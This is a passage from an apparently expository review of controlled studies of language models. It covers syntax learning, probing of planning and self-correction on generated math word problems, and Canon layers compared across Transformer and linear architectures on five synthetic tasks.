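These studies may also help explain the strength of uniform attention. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) predicted and experimentally confirmed that convolutional networks improve faster than Transformers on simple nested languages. Convolutional networks apply the same operation at every position, which gives them access to stronger correlations in the data. Uniform attention also treats every position alike.

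### English grammar and models trained on natural text

English is much easier to parse than the strings in Part 1. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with parse trees. After they left out rare rules, the grammar had 156 rules over word categories such as "plural noun". The average string had 28 tokens, and neighbouring categories often determine the structure. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective must form an adjective phrase. A model with only 135,000 parameters wrote correct strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million did so 99% of the time. Models this small could not learn the hardest artificial grammar.

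A model can learn most of English phrase structure without a full parse table, so success on the artificial grammars doesn't imply that commercial models use one to parse English. It does suggest that Transformers can learn more deeply nested structure than English sentences usually require.

Models trained on natural text represent some syntax. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier studies in which probes recovered approximate parse trees from BERT-like models, including one by Hewitt and Manning that compared activations with the distances between words in the tree. These studies agree only broadly with Part 1. Most of them examined encoders, which did worse than GPT-2 on deep structure in the artificial grammars, and they don't test whether a GPT-style model stores each phrase at its last word.

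A model's behaviour can also show whether it has learned nested structure. A model generalises hierarchically if it applies rules to the structure of a sentence rather than the order of its words. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", for example, the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found hierarchical generalisation in Transformers trained on natural language, although nothing in their design favours it. In the paper's own experiments on five synthetic datasets, Transformers trained to classify strings or to convert one string into another often failed to generalise this way. What a model has to predict therefore affects whether it learns nested structure, which is also how Allen-Zhu and Li explain the gap between GPT-2 and DeBERTa.

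## Generated grade-school math: planning a solution and correcting mistakes

Word problems also require hidden work, because the solver has to find out which quantities depend on which before calculating anything. In Part 2.1, Ye and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on generated problems that imitate GSM8K. The models solved nearly all new problems of the lengths they had trained on, and most longer ones. They also skipped calculations that the answer didn't need, and before they began writing a solution, probes could predict which quantities the answer needed. Part 2.2 found that models make fewer mistakes if their pretraining text contains wrong steps followed by corrections.

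### How the program writes a problem

The program has four sets of nested categories, one of which is school, classroom, backpack and stationery, with about 100 items in each category. For each problem, it picks two to four neighbouring categories and a few items from each, then decides which items contain which. One problem might have film studios at Central High, with school daypacks and messenger backpacks in each film studio. Each link is a quantity that needs a value, such as the number of film studios at Central High.

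The program then sets each value, either to a random whole number from 0 to 22 or to a result that depends on up to four other quantities. The dependencies never form a loop. The program describes each quantity in one sentence and shuffles the sentences, so their order is unrelated to the order of the calculation. The question comes at the end in some datasets and at the beginning in others.

The problem text never gives totals for a category. To find the number of backpacks in a film studio, a model has to include both daypacks and messenger backpacks. It can learn these categories only from many problems, since each one contains just a few of the 100 items. Anything not mentioned in a problem counts as zero.

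The program also writes the solution, which covers only the quantities needed for the answer, each after the quantities it depends on. Each sentence names a quantity, assigns it a random letter and calculates it one operation at a time. The number of operations is the main measure of difficulty.

### One problem, step by step

The shorter of the two examples in Part 2.1 has seven operations. In more natural English than the program's, it reads:

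- Riverview High has 5 times as many film studios as the sum of the backpacks in each film studio and the school daypacks in each dance studio.
- Each film studio has 12 more school daypacks than the sum of its messenger backpacks and the film studios at Central High.
- The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the school daypacks in each dance studio and the messenger backpacks in each film studio.
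- The number of dance studios at Riverview High is the sum of the backpacks, messenger backpacks and school daypacks in each film studio and the backpacks at Central High.
- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- How many backpacks does Central High have?

A person would probably work backwards from the question. The number of backpacks at Central High is its number of film studios times the number of backpacks in each studio, which is the sum of that studio's school daypacks and messenger backpacks. Tracing each quantity back to known numbers gives the solution in the table. Whenever a result exceeds 22, we subtract 23 until it is 22 or less.

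| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks per dance studio | stated | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks per film studio | stated | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| School daypacks per film studio | 12 + (13 + 7) = 32 | 9 |
| Backpacks per film studio | 9 + 13 | 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

The solution leaves out the two quantities at Riverview High. Once we know the backpacks per film studio, we could calculate Riverview's film studios as 5 × (22 + 17), but the answer doesn't depend on them. A quantity can therefore be ready even when it isn't needed. Central High's backpacks are needed, but they aren't ready at the start.

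### Longer problems than any in training

Ye and colleagues made two datasets. The medium one has problems of up to 15 operations for training and 20 to 23 for the tests on longer problems, and the hard one has up to 21 for training and 28 to 32 for those tests. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so a model could memorise every type of solution. The medium problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion possible solution patterns, and no pattern appears in both training and test. The program generated new problems throughout training, which used about 39 billion tokens for the medium dataset and 52 billion for the hard one.

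The models were 12-layer GPT-2 networks with rotary position encodings. A program checked every step of their solutions, not just the final number. The table shows the accuracy of Part 2.2's baseline models on problems with the question at the end.

| Test problems | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths in the training data | 99.9% | 100% |
| Longest length in the training data (15 or 21 operations) | 99.1% | 99.4% |
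| Shortest of the longer tests (20 or 28) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Longest test (23 or 32) | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| Long problem with a different question | 91.6% | 91.4% |

For the last row, the program generated a long problem and then asked about a different quantity in it, which changes the mix of problems considerably.

The models could not have solved the longer problems by recalling a stored solution pattern, but they were less reliable on them. If they had made errors at the same rate per operation as in problems with 15 operations, they would have solved about 98.6% of those with 23, but they solved 77.7%.

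Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from spring 2024. They simplified the English, limited the arithmetic to the numbers 0 to 4, and gave five worked examples. GPT-4o solved 26 of 30 problems with seven operations but only 15 of 30 with eleven. Always answering 0 would have been right about 30% of the time. Neither model had trained on such problems, so the results show that the problems were hard for models of that time but don't show that small models reason better.

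### Objections to the data

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, argues that these experiments are almost irrelevant to how large models solve word problems. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the problems gibberish, with good reason. In one original sentence, the number of "each The Fresh Market's Ice Cream" equals 13 more than a difference between two other such quantities. All the sentences follow one template. And because the arithmetic is modulo 23, so that numbers return to 0 after 22, seven children who each have 20 cookies have two cookies in total.

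Davis also disputes the claim of diversity, arguing that the billions or trillions of patterns amount to only four or five choices per operation, far fewer than ordinary English offers. Real GSM8K problems are short stories that require common sense. In one, a farmer sells milk, and the reader has to understand that this leaves her with less milk and more money. He is also unimpressed by the results on longer problems, because those problems differ from the training problems only in length.

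Ye and colleagues removed common sense and difficult arithmetic so that any failure would be a failure of logical reasoning. They say the conclusions also hold with arithmetic modulo 2003 instead of 23, which answers the complaint about arithmetic but not the one about relevance. High accuracy on these problems is weak evidence of how a model would handle the farmer's milk. But it does show that a Transformer can learn to follow long chains of dependencies, so we can study how it does this.

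### Planning before the first step

The models' correct solutions to the ordinary test problems contained almost no unneeded quantities, averaging 0.00 per solution even at the longest lengths. With a different question, the average rose to at most about 0.4. Davis accepts this finding and calls it rather interesting.

To write such a solution, a model has to distinguish the quantities it needs from those that are merely ready to compute. The training text contains no backward reasoning from the question, so the model must make this distinction internally. To find out when it does so, Ye and colleagues adapted Q-probing, which Part 3.1 used to predict facts from a person's name alone. They cut off the text at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity and had the probe predict a property of that quantity. The table shows results for hard problems with 32 operations and the question at the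 end.

| What the probe predicts | Where the text stops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer needs the quantity | After the question, before the solution | 95.5% |
| Whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through others | Before the question | 99.2% if it does, 98.7% if not |
| Whether the model can compute the quantity next | After a step of the solution | 98.9% |
| Whether the quantity is both needed and ready | After a step of the solution | 98.3% overall, 90.4% if it is |

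Two more probes predicted whether the model had already computed a quantity and what its value was. Probes on untrained models did much worse than those on trained ones, except on the longest problems. Overall accuracy can mislead, as the last row shows, because few quantities are both needed and ready to compute at a given moment. A probe that always predicted no would be right 92% of the time.

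A model could write the shortest solution one step at a time, checking before each step whether a quantity it can already compute is needed for the answer. Davis therefore goes too far in arguing that a model can't do this reliably without working out the whole solution first, and that the planning result adds nothing to the finding about short solutions. The probe shows that the activations contain nearly the full list of needed quantities before the first step. It doesn't show that the model uses this list, and the grammar probes have the same limit.

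Ye and colleagues were most surprised by the second row, which shows that the activations already encode which quantities depend on which before the question appears, including quantities that turn out not to matter. People usually work backwards from the question and ignore irrelevant quantities. Ye and colleagues call this the first evidence, to their knowledge, that a language model learns useful skills beyond those needed to fit its training data, and suggest it may hint at how general intelligence arises.

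Davis's objection to this claim is convincing. The models were trained to predict every token, including those of the problem text, and knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. Since the dependencies never form a loop, a sentence that defines the film studios at Central High can't refer to anything that depends on them. A model that tracks all the dependencies can rule out such continuations, so the skill may not go beyond fitting the data.

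These models follow long chains of dependencies without writing anything, which fits the contrast in Part 3.2 between information in the prompt and facts stored in the parameters. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu compares architectures using graph-traversal tasks based on this kind of planning.

### Where the mistakes come from

The probes tend to make the same mistakes as the models. Ye and colleagues looked at correct solutions that contained unneeded quantities, using the hard problems with a changed question. The probe was right about whether the answer needed a quantity roughly 90% of the time overall, but only 17% to 24% of the time for the unneeded quantities that the model went on to calculate. The activations therefore usually encoded these quantities as needed before the solution began, and the researchers could have predicted many of the extra steps.

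Most wrong answers began when the model named a quantity that was not ready to be calculated. On the hard problems, the probe for readiness was right about 57% to 64% of the time for these first wrong quantities, compared with 99% for quantities in general. In roughly 40% of cases, the probe therefore found the quantity wrongly marked as ready in the model's activations. Ye and colleagues conclude that many mistakes are systematic and don't come from randomness in choosing words. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also calculated quantities that were unneeded or not ready, but the researchers had no access to their activations, so the cause could be different.

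### Depth and size

OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws found that a model's loss on web text depends mainly on its size, and hardly on whether it has many narrow layers or a few wide ones. In Part 3.3, only size mattered for storing facts. To test whether the same holds for reasoning, Ye and colleagues trained models with 4 to 20 layers at two sizes, about that of the small GPT-2 and about twice that. Width is the number of activations per token. The accuracies are averages over all the tests, using the best of two training runs and two ways of generating text.

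| Layers | Smaller models: width | Accuracy | Larger models: width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

The 20-layer model with a width of 576 did far better than the 4-layer model with a width of 1,920, which has about twice as many parameters. Most of the gain came from increasing the depth from 4 to 8 layers. Beyond that, more layers helped mainly on long problems. Among the smaller models, accuracy on hard problems with 32 operations and the question at the end rose from 82.2% with 8 layers to 87.4% with 20.

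Probing the model's layers suggests why depth helps. In the example, the film studios at Central High are one link from the answer, and the school daypacks in each dance studio are two. Probes on early layers predicted well whether the answer needed quantities one or two links away, but only probes on later layers did so for more distant quantities. The model seems to work backwards from the question over successive layers, so a network with few layers can't plan as far.

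Ye and colleagues caution that a model would need less depth if the training text spelled out the backward reasoning, and that a chain of t links doesn't require exactly t layers, since one layer may handle several. They still claim that depth matters even when solutions are written out step by step, because the model must choose each next step internally. On their conference summary slide, they say the result refutes OpenAI's scaling law. In the paper, they suggest that the two findings could be reconciled because mathematics is a tiny part of web text, so the average loss could hide a large effect of depth on mathematical reasoning.

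Models trained on natural data don't seem to use their depth this way. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) estimated how many layers contribute substantially in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by comparing activations between layers and decoding predictions from intermediate ones. The models under-used their depth regardless of size, training method or task difficulty. The tests included GSM8K, and some of the models had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

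These results are compatible with Part 2.1. The small models saw only problems where long hidden planning helps, and it rarely helps with most web text. Reasoning models also write out much of their planning, and Ye and colleagues expect depth to matter less in that case. So we can say that a shallow network can't learn this kind of planning well, but not that adding layers to a commercial model would make it reason better.

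### Detecting a mistake and going back

The models' most common mistake on the generated problems is to name a quantity that can't be calculated yet. Once a model has written the name, it can't delete it and usually calculates a wrong value. In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues suspect that models don't correct such errors immediately because the web has few examples of corrections. People who notice an error in an article delete the error before publishing.

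Part 2.2 starts from the readiness probe. Unlike Part 2.1, which stressed the roughly 40% of first wrong quantities that the activations mark as ready, it stresses the other 60%, for which the activations show that something is wrong as soon as the model has written the quantity's name. Ye and colleagues call this regret. They suggest that naming a quantity makes the model attend to the inputs for its calculation, which reveals that some are missing.

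To use this signal, they ran the probe after every sentence. If it flagged a quantity as not ready, the program returned to the end of the previous sentence and had the model generate again from there, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which develops several candidate solutions in parallel and keeps the most probable, hardly helped even with 32 candidates.

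The gain is small because the probe is right only about 60% of the time on the model's actual mistakes. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but most of the quantities it judges are easy cases. Replacing it with a perfect detector improved the model's accuracy substantially.

### Mistakes in the pretraining text

Ye and colleagues then changed the pretraining text. At the start of each solution sentence, the program inserted a wrong quantity with a fixed probability (the error rate), followed by a marker that means "go back". It could insert several in a row. In the example, the text after the second row of the table might contain Central High's backpacks, the marker, and then the correct continuation with the film studios. All models trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows accuracy with the question at the end and the average over all the tests.

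| Error rate | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 32 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

Accuracy generally rose with the error rate, and the gains were largest on the longest problems. When the question came first, accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations rose from 78.3% without errors to 94.5% at an error rate of 50%.

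Models trained on many mistakes still made few of their own. With an error rate of 20% in the training data, they went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. At each step in the data, a correct quantity is still much more likely to come next than any particular wrong one. Suppose two quantities are ready and eight are not, and the error rate is 50%. Each correct quantity then comes next 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours the most probable continuation still chooses correctly. The grammar models trained on damaged strings behaved similarly.

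At an error rate of 50%, the models went back two to four times per problem. Leaving the wrong quantities out of the training loss made them go back less often but barely changed the accuracy, so ordinary training is enough. Apart from the retries, the solutions stayed as short as before.

Ye and colleagues don't explain in detail why the corrections help. One likely reason is that they train the model to check whether a quantity is ready to be calculated. After each named quantity, the next token is either the start of a calculation or the marker for going back, and the model can't predict which without this check. Correct solutions don't train the check directly, because a calculation always follows the named quantity.

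### Adding the skill after pretraining

Most developers can't pretrain a model from scratch, so Ye and colleagues also tried teaching models pretrained only on correct solutions to correct mistakes. Simple fine-tuning was enough to teach the models to detect errors, but teaching them to correct errors was much harder. The table compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at an error rate of 20%. The rank of the added matrices limits how much LoRA can change the model.

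| Training | Average accuracy | Same, with wrong quantities left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% | |
| Then LoRA with the smallest rank (4) | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then LoRA with the best rank (128) | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Then full fine-tuning | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Corrected mistakes from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

LoRA barely helped, and with a small rank it made results worse. Ye and colleagues tried many ranks and trained for about as long as in pretraining. They suspect that a model has to revise its internal calculations to find an alternative after a mistake, which may require larger changes than LoRA allows.

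Full fine-tuning worked, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Models trained on corrected mistakes from the start did about equally well with the same total number of tokens, so training on correct solutions first didn't help.

The researchers conclude that corrections belong in pretraining, and they wrote on a conference slide that one must pretrain a model with mistakes. The results in their table support a weaker claim. A small adjustment after pretraining failed, but a model can learn to correct errors at that stage if training changes all its parameters and supplies enough examples.

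### Mistakes that need no understanding

Real solutions come without labelled mistakes, and Ye and colleagues did not trust GPT-4 to produce them reliably, so they tested two simple ways to insert fake ones. One inserts a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution too early, followed by the marker for going back. The other does the same with any quantity from the problem that the solution has not yet mentioned. The table gives the average over all the tests, which is 91.8% for training on correct solutions alone.

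| Error rate | Real mistakes | Quantity from a later step | Any unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% | 88.9% |

At moderate rates, inserting quantities from later steps worked about as well as inserting real mistakes. It requires splitting the solution into sentences but not understanding the problem. Ye and colleagues say this teaches the model not to skip steps. They suggest using a language model to rewrite natural math solutions in a similar way, but did not have the computing power to test this.

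At an error rate of 50%, the same method did serious harm, probably because many of the fake mistakes are correct steps. In the example, the program could place the messenger backpacks before the first step and then go back, although the text states their number and the model could calculate them at any time. If this happens often, the model learns to abandon correct steps. Anyone using this method on real text would have to keep the error rate low.

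### Self-correction in models trained on natural text

If web text contains few immediate corrections, models pretrained on it should rarely correct themselves. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that pretrained models reflected on their own solutions in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, a set of harder math problems. Reflection was far more common in models trained on the output of other models that had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The pretrained models' activations nevertheless differed between reflective and non-reflective states. Part 2.2 similarly found that activations often contained signs of an error that the model did not correct.

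The ability also grows during ordinary pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave partly trained OLMo-2 models tasks containing deliberate errors. The models showed at least some ability to correct them in about 64% of task attempts, though they seldom reflected explicitly. In a test of reasoning about short programs, they started reflecting much earlier in training than they started correcting the error. The researchers were surprised by this much reflection in models trained on ordinary web text, and don't yet know which parts of the text produce it.

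*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarises earlier studies of models that review their own answers, and concludes that their main weakness is finding mistakes rather than fixing them. This seems to contradict Part 2.2, where finding mistakes is the easier skill.

The studies measure detection differently, though. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to recognise one kind of error at the place where it occurs, whereas the studies of self-review ask a model to find any error in a finished text. GPT-4o showed the same weakness when Ye and colleagues asked it to check a wrong solution. It could answer that the solution was correct even when they told it which line contained the error. A model's activations may contain information about a mistake that doesn't appear in its answer to such a request. Detection was not so easy in Part 2.2 either, since the probe caught only about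 60% of real mistakes.

Reinforcement learning can also teach models to correct mistakes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used controlled synthetic tasks to study how much it can add to pretraining. Adding mid-training, a stage of targeted training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems, for the same amount of computation. Models needed some exposure to rare kinds of context in pretraining to handle them, but only a little.

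Studies on natural data give similar results. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which mid-training on a small, high-quality set of reasoning examples led to substantial gains, particularly in mathematics. In another study it cites, adding generated examples of useful reasoning habits during mid-training improved the results of later reinforcement learning, though it notes that this study used small datasets and narrow tasks. Mid-training changes all of a model's parameters, so these gains are consistent with the success of full fine-tuning in Part 2.2. They don't support the stronger claim that a model has to see corrections from the beginning of pretraining.

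## Five synthetic tasks for comparing model architectures

Most of the experiments so far varied the training text and used only a few architectures. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu instead trained many architectures on the same text. He designed five artificial tasks to compare Transformers with linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. Using these tasks, he developed Canon layers, a small addition that gives each token direct access to its nearest neighbours and improved nearly every model he tried. Tests on web text confirmed some of these results, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from random variation.

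### Noise in ordinary comparisons

Academic researchers often compare architectures by training models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and testing them on standard benchmarks, where a new design may gain 2 points. To see whether chance could produce such a gain, Allen-Zhu trained one Llama model with eight random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points on many benchmarks, and by up to 9 points on one test of finding information in documents. The scores still varied a lot when he fixed the order of the data and changed only the starting parameters.

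Training every design with many seeds would average out this noise, at great expense, but leave two other problems. Web text mixes many skills, so a low loss can come from a skill other than the one being compared. Mamba, a linear model, often reaches a lower loss than other models early in training because it memorises quickly, yet it does poorly on complex reasoning. Some skills also don't appear at this scale. If all models guess on two-step questions, we can't tell from their scores which would learn the skill best from better data.

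### What the tasks had to test

Allen-Zhu therefore turned to synthetic tasks, which he chose by four criteria:

- The task must need many layers. Small, shallow models can already copy tokens or look up a single item, so such tasks hardly separate good designs from bad ones.
- The model must answer without writing intermediate steps. A model that does four steps internally for each of eight written steps completes 32 in total, but only the four depend on its architecture.
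- The tests must not use inputs longer than those in training. Results on longer inputs depend heavily on the random seed, and designs tuned for them can do worse at ordinary lengths.
- The skill must be widely useful and not one that a model could leave to a tool. Llama3-70B adds 452,352 and 547,647 incorrectly, but it could run a program for that, and Allen-Zhu attributes such errors to a lack of examples rather than to the architecture.

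### The five tasks

| Task | Skill | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Given C→A, B→D, A→B and D→C, which item is three steps after A? | C |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | Given A→C, B→C, C→E and B→D, what does E depend on? | A, B, C |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Anya Briar Forger was born on … | October 2, 1996 |
| Mano | Manipulating stored knowledge | + × 5 7 − 3 9, starting again at 0 after 22 | 6 |
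| Lano | Nested structure | Write a string that the grammar allows | a string such as 3 3 1 1 2 |

In Depo, the arrows form a single closed loop, but the program lists them in random order. To answer the question in the table, the model has to follow A→B→D→C internally and write only C. The easier version has up to 375 items and questions of up to eight steps, or hops. The harder version has up to 125 items and 16 hops, and each item's name is five to seven tokens long, drawn from a tiny vocabulary, so the model must also work out where each name begins and ends.

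Brevo keeps the planning part of the word problems in Part 2.1 but removes the words and arithmetic. An arrow from A to C means C depends on A. The model must list everything the queried item depends on, with each item after its own dependencies, so both A, B, C and B, A, C are correct. One missing or extra item makes the whole answer wrong. To write the first item, the model only has to trace one chain back from the queried item to an item that depends on nothing, although Allen-Zhu says it has to work out the full order first. Listing exactly the right items still requires following every branch.

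Capo repeats the experiment with invented biographies from Part 3.3 and uses the same measure, stored bits per parameter. Each person's biography appears only 100 times because longer training nearly erases the differences between architectures.

Mano tests arithmetic on stored facts. Each operator comes before its two operands, so the expression in the table means (5 × 7) + (3 − 9). Modulo 23, the product 35 is 12 and the difference −6 is 17, so the sum is 29, which is 6. Expressions have up to 16 operations, and the model must give the result without writing intermediate steps. It learns the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables during training, so it has to retrieve facts from its parameters as well as combine them, whereas in Depo and Brevo all the information is in the prompt.

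Lano uses the hardest grammar from Part 1 and two new ones with another level of rules. The strings can be 1,000 tokens long, up from about 500. Doubling the length of a string makes it eight times as much work to check with the cubic parsing method from Part 1. The model writes a complete string from scratch, and a program tests whether it obeys the grammar.

For every task except Capo, Allen-Zhu trained models of four sizes, with 8 or 12 layers and 512 or 768 activations per token, at three levels of difficulty. Comparing architectures on all twelve combinations is less sensitive to luck than comparing them on one, but luck still matters on the hardest tasks. In Mano, a smaller model sometimes beat a larger one even when he kept the best of eight runs for each.

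All the architectures trained on the same examples for the same number of steps, so the scores measure how quickly each one learns a skill. A model that fails might succeed with longer training.

### Why attention is wasteful for neighbouring tokens

If a text contains the tokens A B and A appears again later, a good model should predict B, though this is harder than it looks.

In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and collects the values of those that match. Matching the second A with the first A doesn't retrieve the B that followed the first A. A GPT-style model only looks backwards, so the activations at the first A contain nothing about B.

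The usual solution takes two attention layers. In the first, B attends to the token before it and records that this token was A. In the second, the later A attends to the position recorded as following an A, which is B, and the model predicts B. The first layer searches the whole text just to pass information from one token to the next, which Allen-Zhu compares to shooting a bird with a cannon. Feed-forward layers can't pass this information because they process each token separately.

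In a small experiment, models had to copy a sequence of 500 tokens. A model with one attention layer needed 128 activations per token, while 16 were enough for a model with two layers. A single layer can do the task, for instance by collecting most of the text in one place, but only inefficiently.

### The Canon layer

A Canon layer passes information between neighbours directly. If h_t is the list of activations for token t, the layer computes

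h′_t = w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3},

where w₀ to w₃ are lists of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Each activation has its own four weights, which are the same at every position in the text. The name comes from the musical canon, in which several voices play one melody with a delay.

In most experiments, Allen-Zhu added this result to the original activations, so the layer's output was h_t + h′_t. This residual connection preserves the information the token already carried, and without it Transformers trained more slowly and less stably.

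In the example, the Canon layer adds part of A's activations to B's. When A appears again, a single attention layer can match it to B's position and retrieve B. One attention layer with a Canon layer copied the 500 tokens perfectly with 16 activations per token.

Canon layers can go in four places in each block of a model.

| Position | Where the Canon layer acts |
|---|---|
| A | On the input to the attention layer |
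| B | Inside the attention layer, on the queries, keys and values |
| C | On the input to the feed-forward layer |
| D | Inside the feed-forward layer, before its non-linear function |

All four together add less than 0.5% to the parameters of the small GPT-2. With a simple implementation, they made each training step of a 1.3-billion-parameter model 12% to 14% slower.

Canon layers perform a convolution, which earlier models also used. H3, Mamba and the published code for GLA all apply a short one inside their recurrent layers, and Primer, a Transformer design from 2021, applies one to queries, keys and values. These convolutions correspond roughly to a Canon layer at position B without the residual connection. In Allen-Zhu's tests, Canon layers at positions A and C alone did much better than Primer's version, so the benefit isn't tied to attention. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights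 clearly did better than no Canon layers.

### What Canon layers did for Transformers

The largest gains were in reasoning depth. A 12-layer Llama model trained on Depo questions of up to eight hops was almost always wrong at four hops. With Canon layers in all four positions, it was right more than half the time at eight hops. On the harder version, the ordinary model failed completely, while the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 hops. A pair of names in the harder version takes up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the four that a Canon layer covers. Allen-Zhu describes the gain both as 200–400% and as two to four times the depth, and the second description fits the results better.

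The gains in Brevo were largest for small models. The table shows how often a Llama model listed exactly the right items on the hardest version with easy names, which has 110 items.

| Layers | Activations per token | Without Canon layers | With Canon layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 12% | 26% |
| 8 | 768 | 10% | 45% |
| 12 | 512 | 40% | 54% |
| 12 | 768 | 53% | 65% |

Accuracy rose most, in relative terms, on long chains of dependencies. For the 8-layer model with 768 activations, accuracy rose from 24% to 62% where the longest chain had one link, and from 3% to 35% where it had five.

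Allen-Zhu summarises the Brevo result as 30% more breadth, because models with Canon layers did about as well on 90 items as ordinary models did on 70. The match is rough, since the largest model scored 92% on 70 items without Canon layers and 81% on 90 items with them.

Canon layers also let the models handle Mano expressions about 30% longer. In Capo, they raised the capacity of Llama models by 10% to 15%, recovering about half of what gated feed-forward layers lose after 100 exposures. Adding Canon layers to models with ordinary feed-forward layers did not lower capacity. In Lano, Canon layers let the models handle grammars about twice as hard.

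Canon layers made position encodings less important. A Llama model without position encodings scored close to zero on most of the tasks, but with Canon layers it matched the version with rotary encodings and slightly beat it on depth. Applying rotary encodings to only a quarter of the dimensions gave the best results. Much of what position encodings do is locate nearby tokens, and Canon layers can do that instead.

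### Why the gain in depth is so large

A Canon layer saves at most one attention layer in the A B example, which can't explain a gain of several hops. Allen-Zhu reports two observations that suggest the gain comes from how the models learn. When he put Canon layers only in the first block, the models recovered a small part of the gain. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned one-hop questions at almost the same speed, but those with Canon layers learned longer chains much faster.

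The models learned to answer one-hop questions in Depo first, then two-hop, then three-hop. Allen-Zhu argues that at each stage, training must keep correcting the lower layers while the upper ones learn. A network that only has to answer two-hop questions may discard details it would need for three hops, such as which item the question named.

Ordinary residual connections carry these corrections down through the layers. In a language model, the information may also have to change at earlier tokens, and Canon layers give the corrections a short path back to them. The argument extends a theory that Allen-Zhu and Li developed for networks that don't process sequences. The two observations rule out the idea that Canon layers only join the pieces of a name, but they don't test the proposed path directly.

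### What linear models gained

An attention layer compares each token with all earlier ones, so its cost per token grows with the length of the text. A linear model keeps a memory of fixed size instead. The simplest of the three that Allen-Zhu compared, gated linear attention (GLA), stores a matrix W and updates it at each token:

W_t = α_t W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ.

The factor α_t lets the old content fade, and the product of the value v_t and the key k_t writes a new association. Later tokens retrieve it by multiplying the matrix by a query. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first removes part of what the matrix already holds for the key, then writes the new value:

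W_t = α_t W_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and β_t sets the strength of the correction. Mamba2 uses another, more elaborate update.

Without Canon layers, GLA was the weakest design overall. Mamba2 did well on the two knowledge tasks but less well on reasoning, while GDN beat Llama on some Brevo tests. This comparison was unfair because Mamba2 and GDN have a built-in short convolution, while Llama and the original GLA do not.

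Adding Canon layers raised GLA's reasoning depth from one hop to four, doubled its reasoning breadth and more than doubled the length of its Mano expressions, so that it matched or beat Mamba2. When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba2's built-in convolution, its results fell to about the level of the original GLA, so the convolution contributed more than the elaborate memory update. GDN gained least from Canon layers. Without its convolution, it did badly on Mano and Lano but almost as well as before on Depo and Brevo.

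Allen-Zhu concludes that much of the recent progress in linear models may come from better mixing of neighbouring tokens. Results on his five tasks strongly support this. GLA with Canon layers came close to the more complicated designs on most measures, though it trailed them on Mano.

### Transformers against linear models

When every model has Canon layers, the remaining differences are more likely to come from attention and the linear memories. The table summarises these differences for Transformers whose rotary encodings cover part of the dimensions.

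| Skill | Result with Canon layers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | Transformers reach 8 hops against 4, or 16 against 4 on the harder version |
| Reasoning breadth | GDN is level with Transformers or slightly ahead, GLA is close and Mamba2 is behind |
| Knowledge capacity | Linear models store about 40% more bits per parameter |
| Manipulating stored knowledge | Mamba2 and GDN match Transformers, and GLA is behind |
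| Nested structure | Transformers lead, and the three linear models are about equal |

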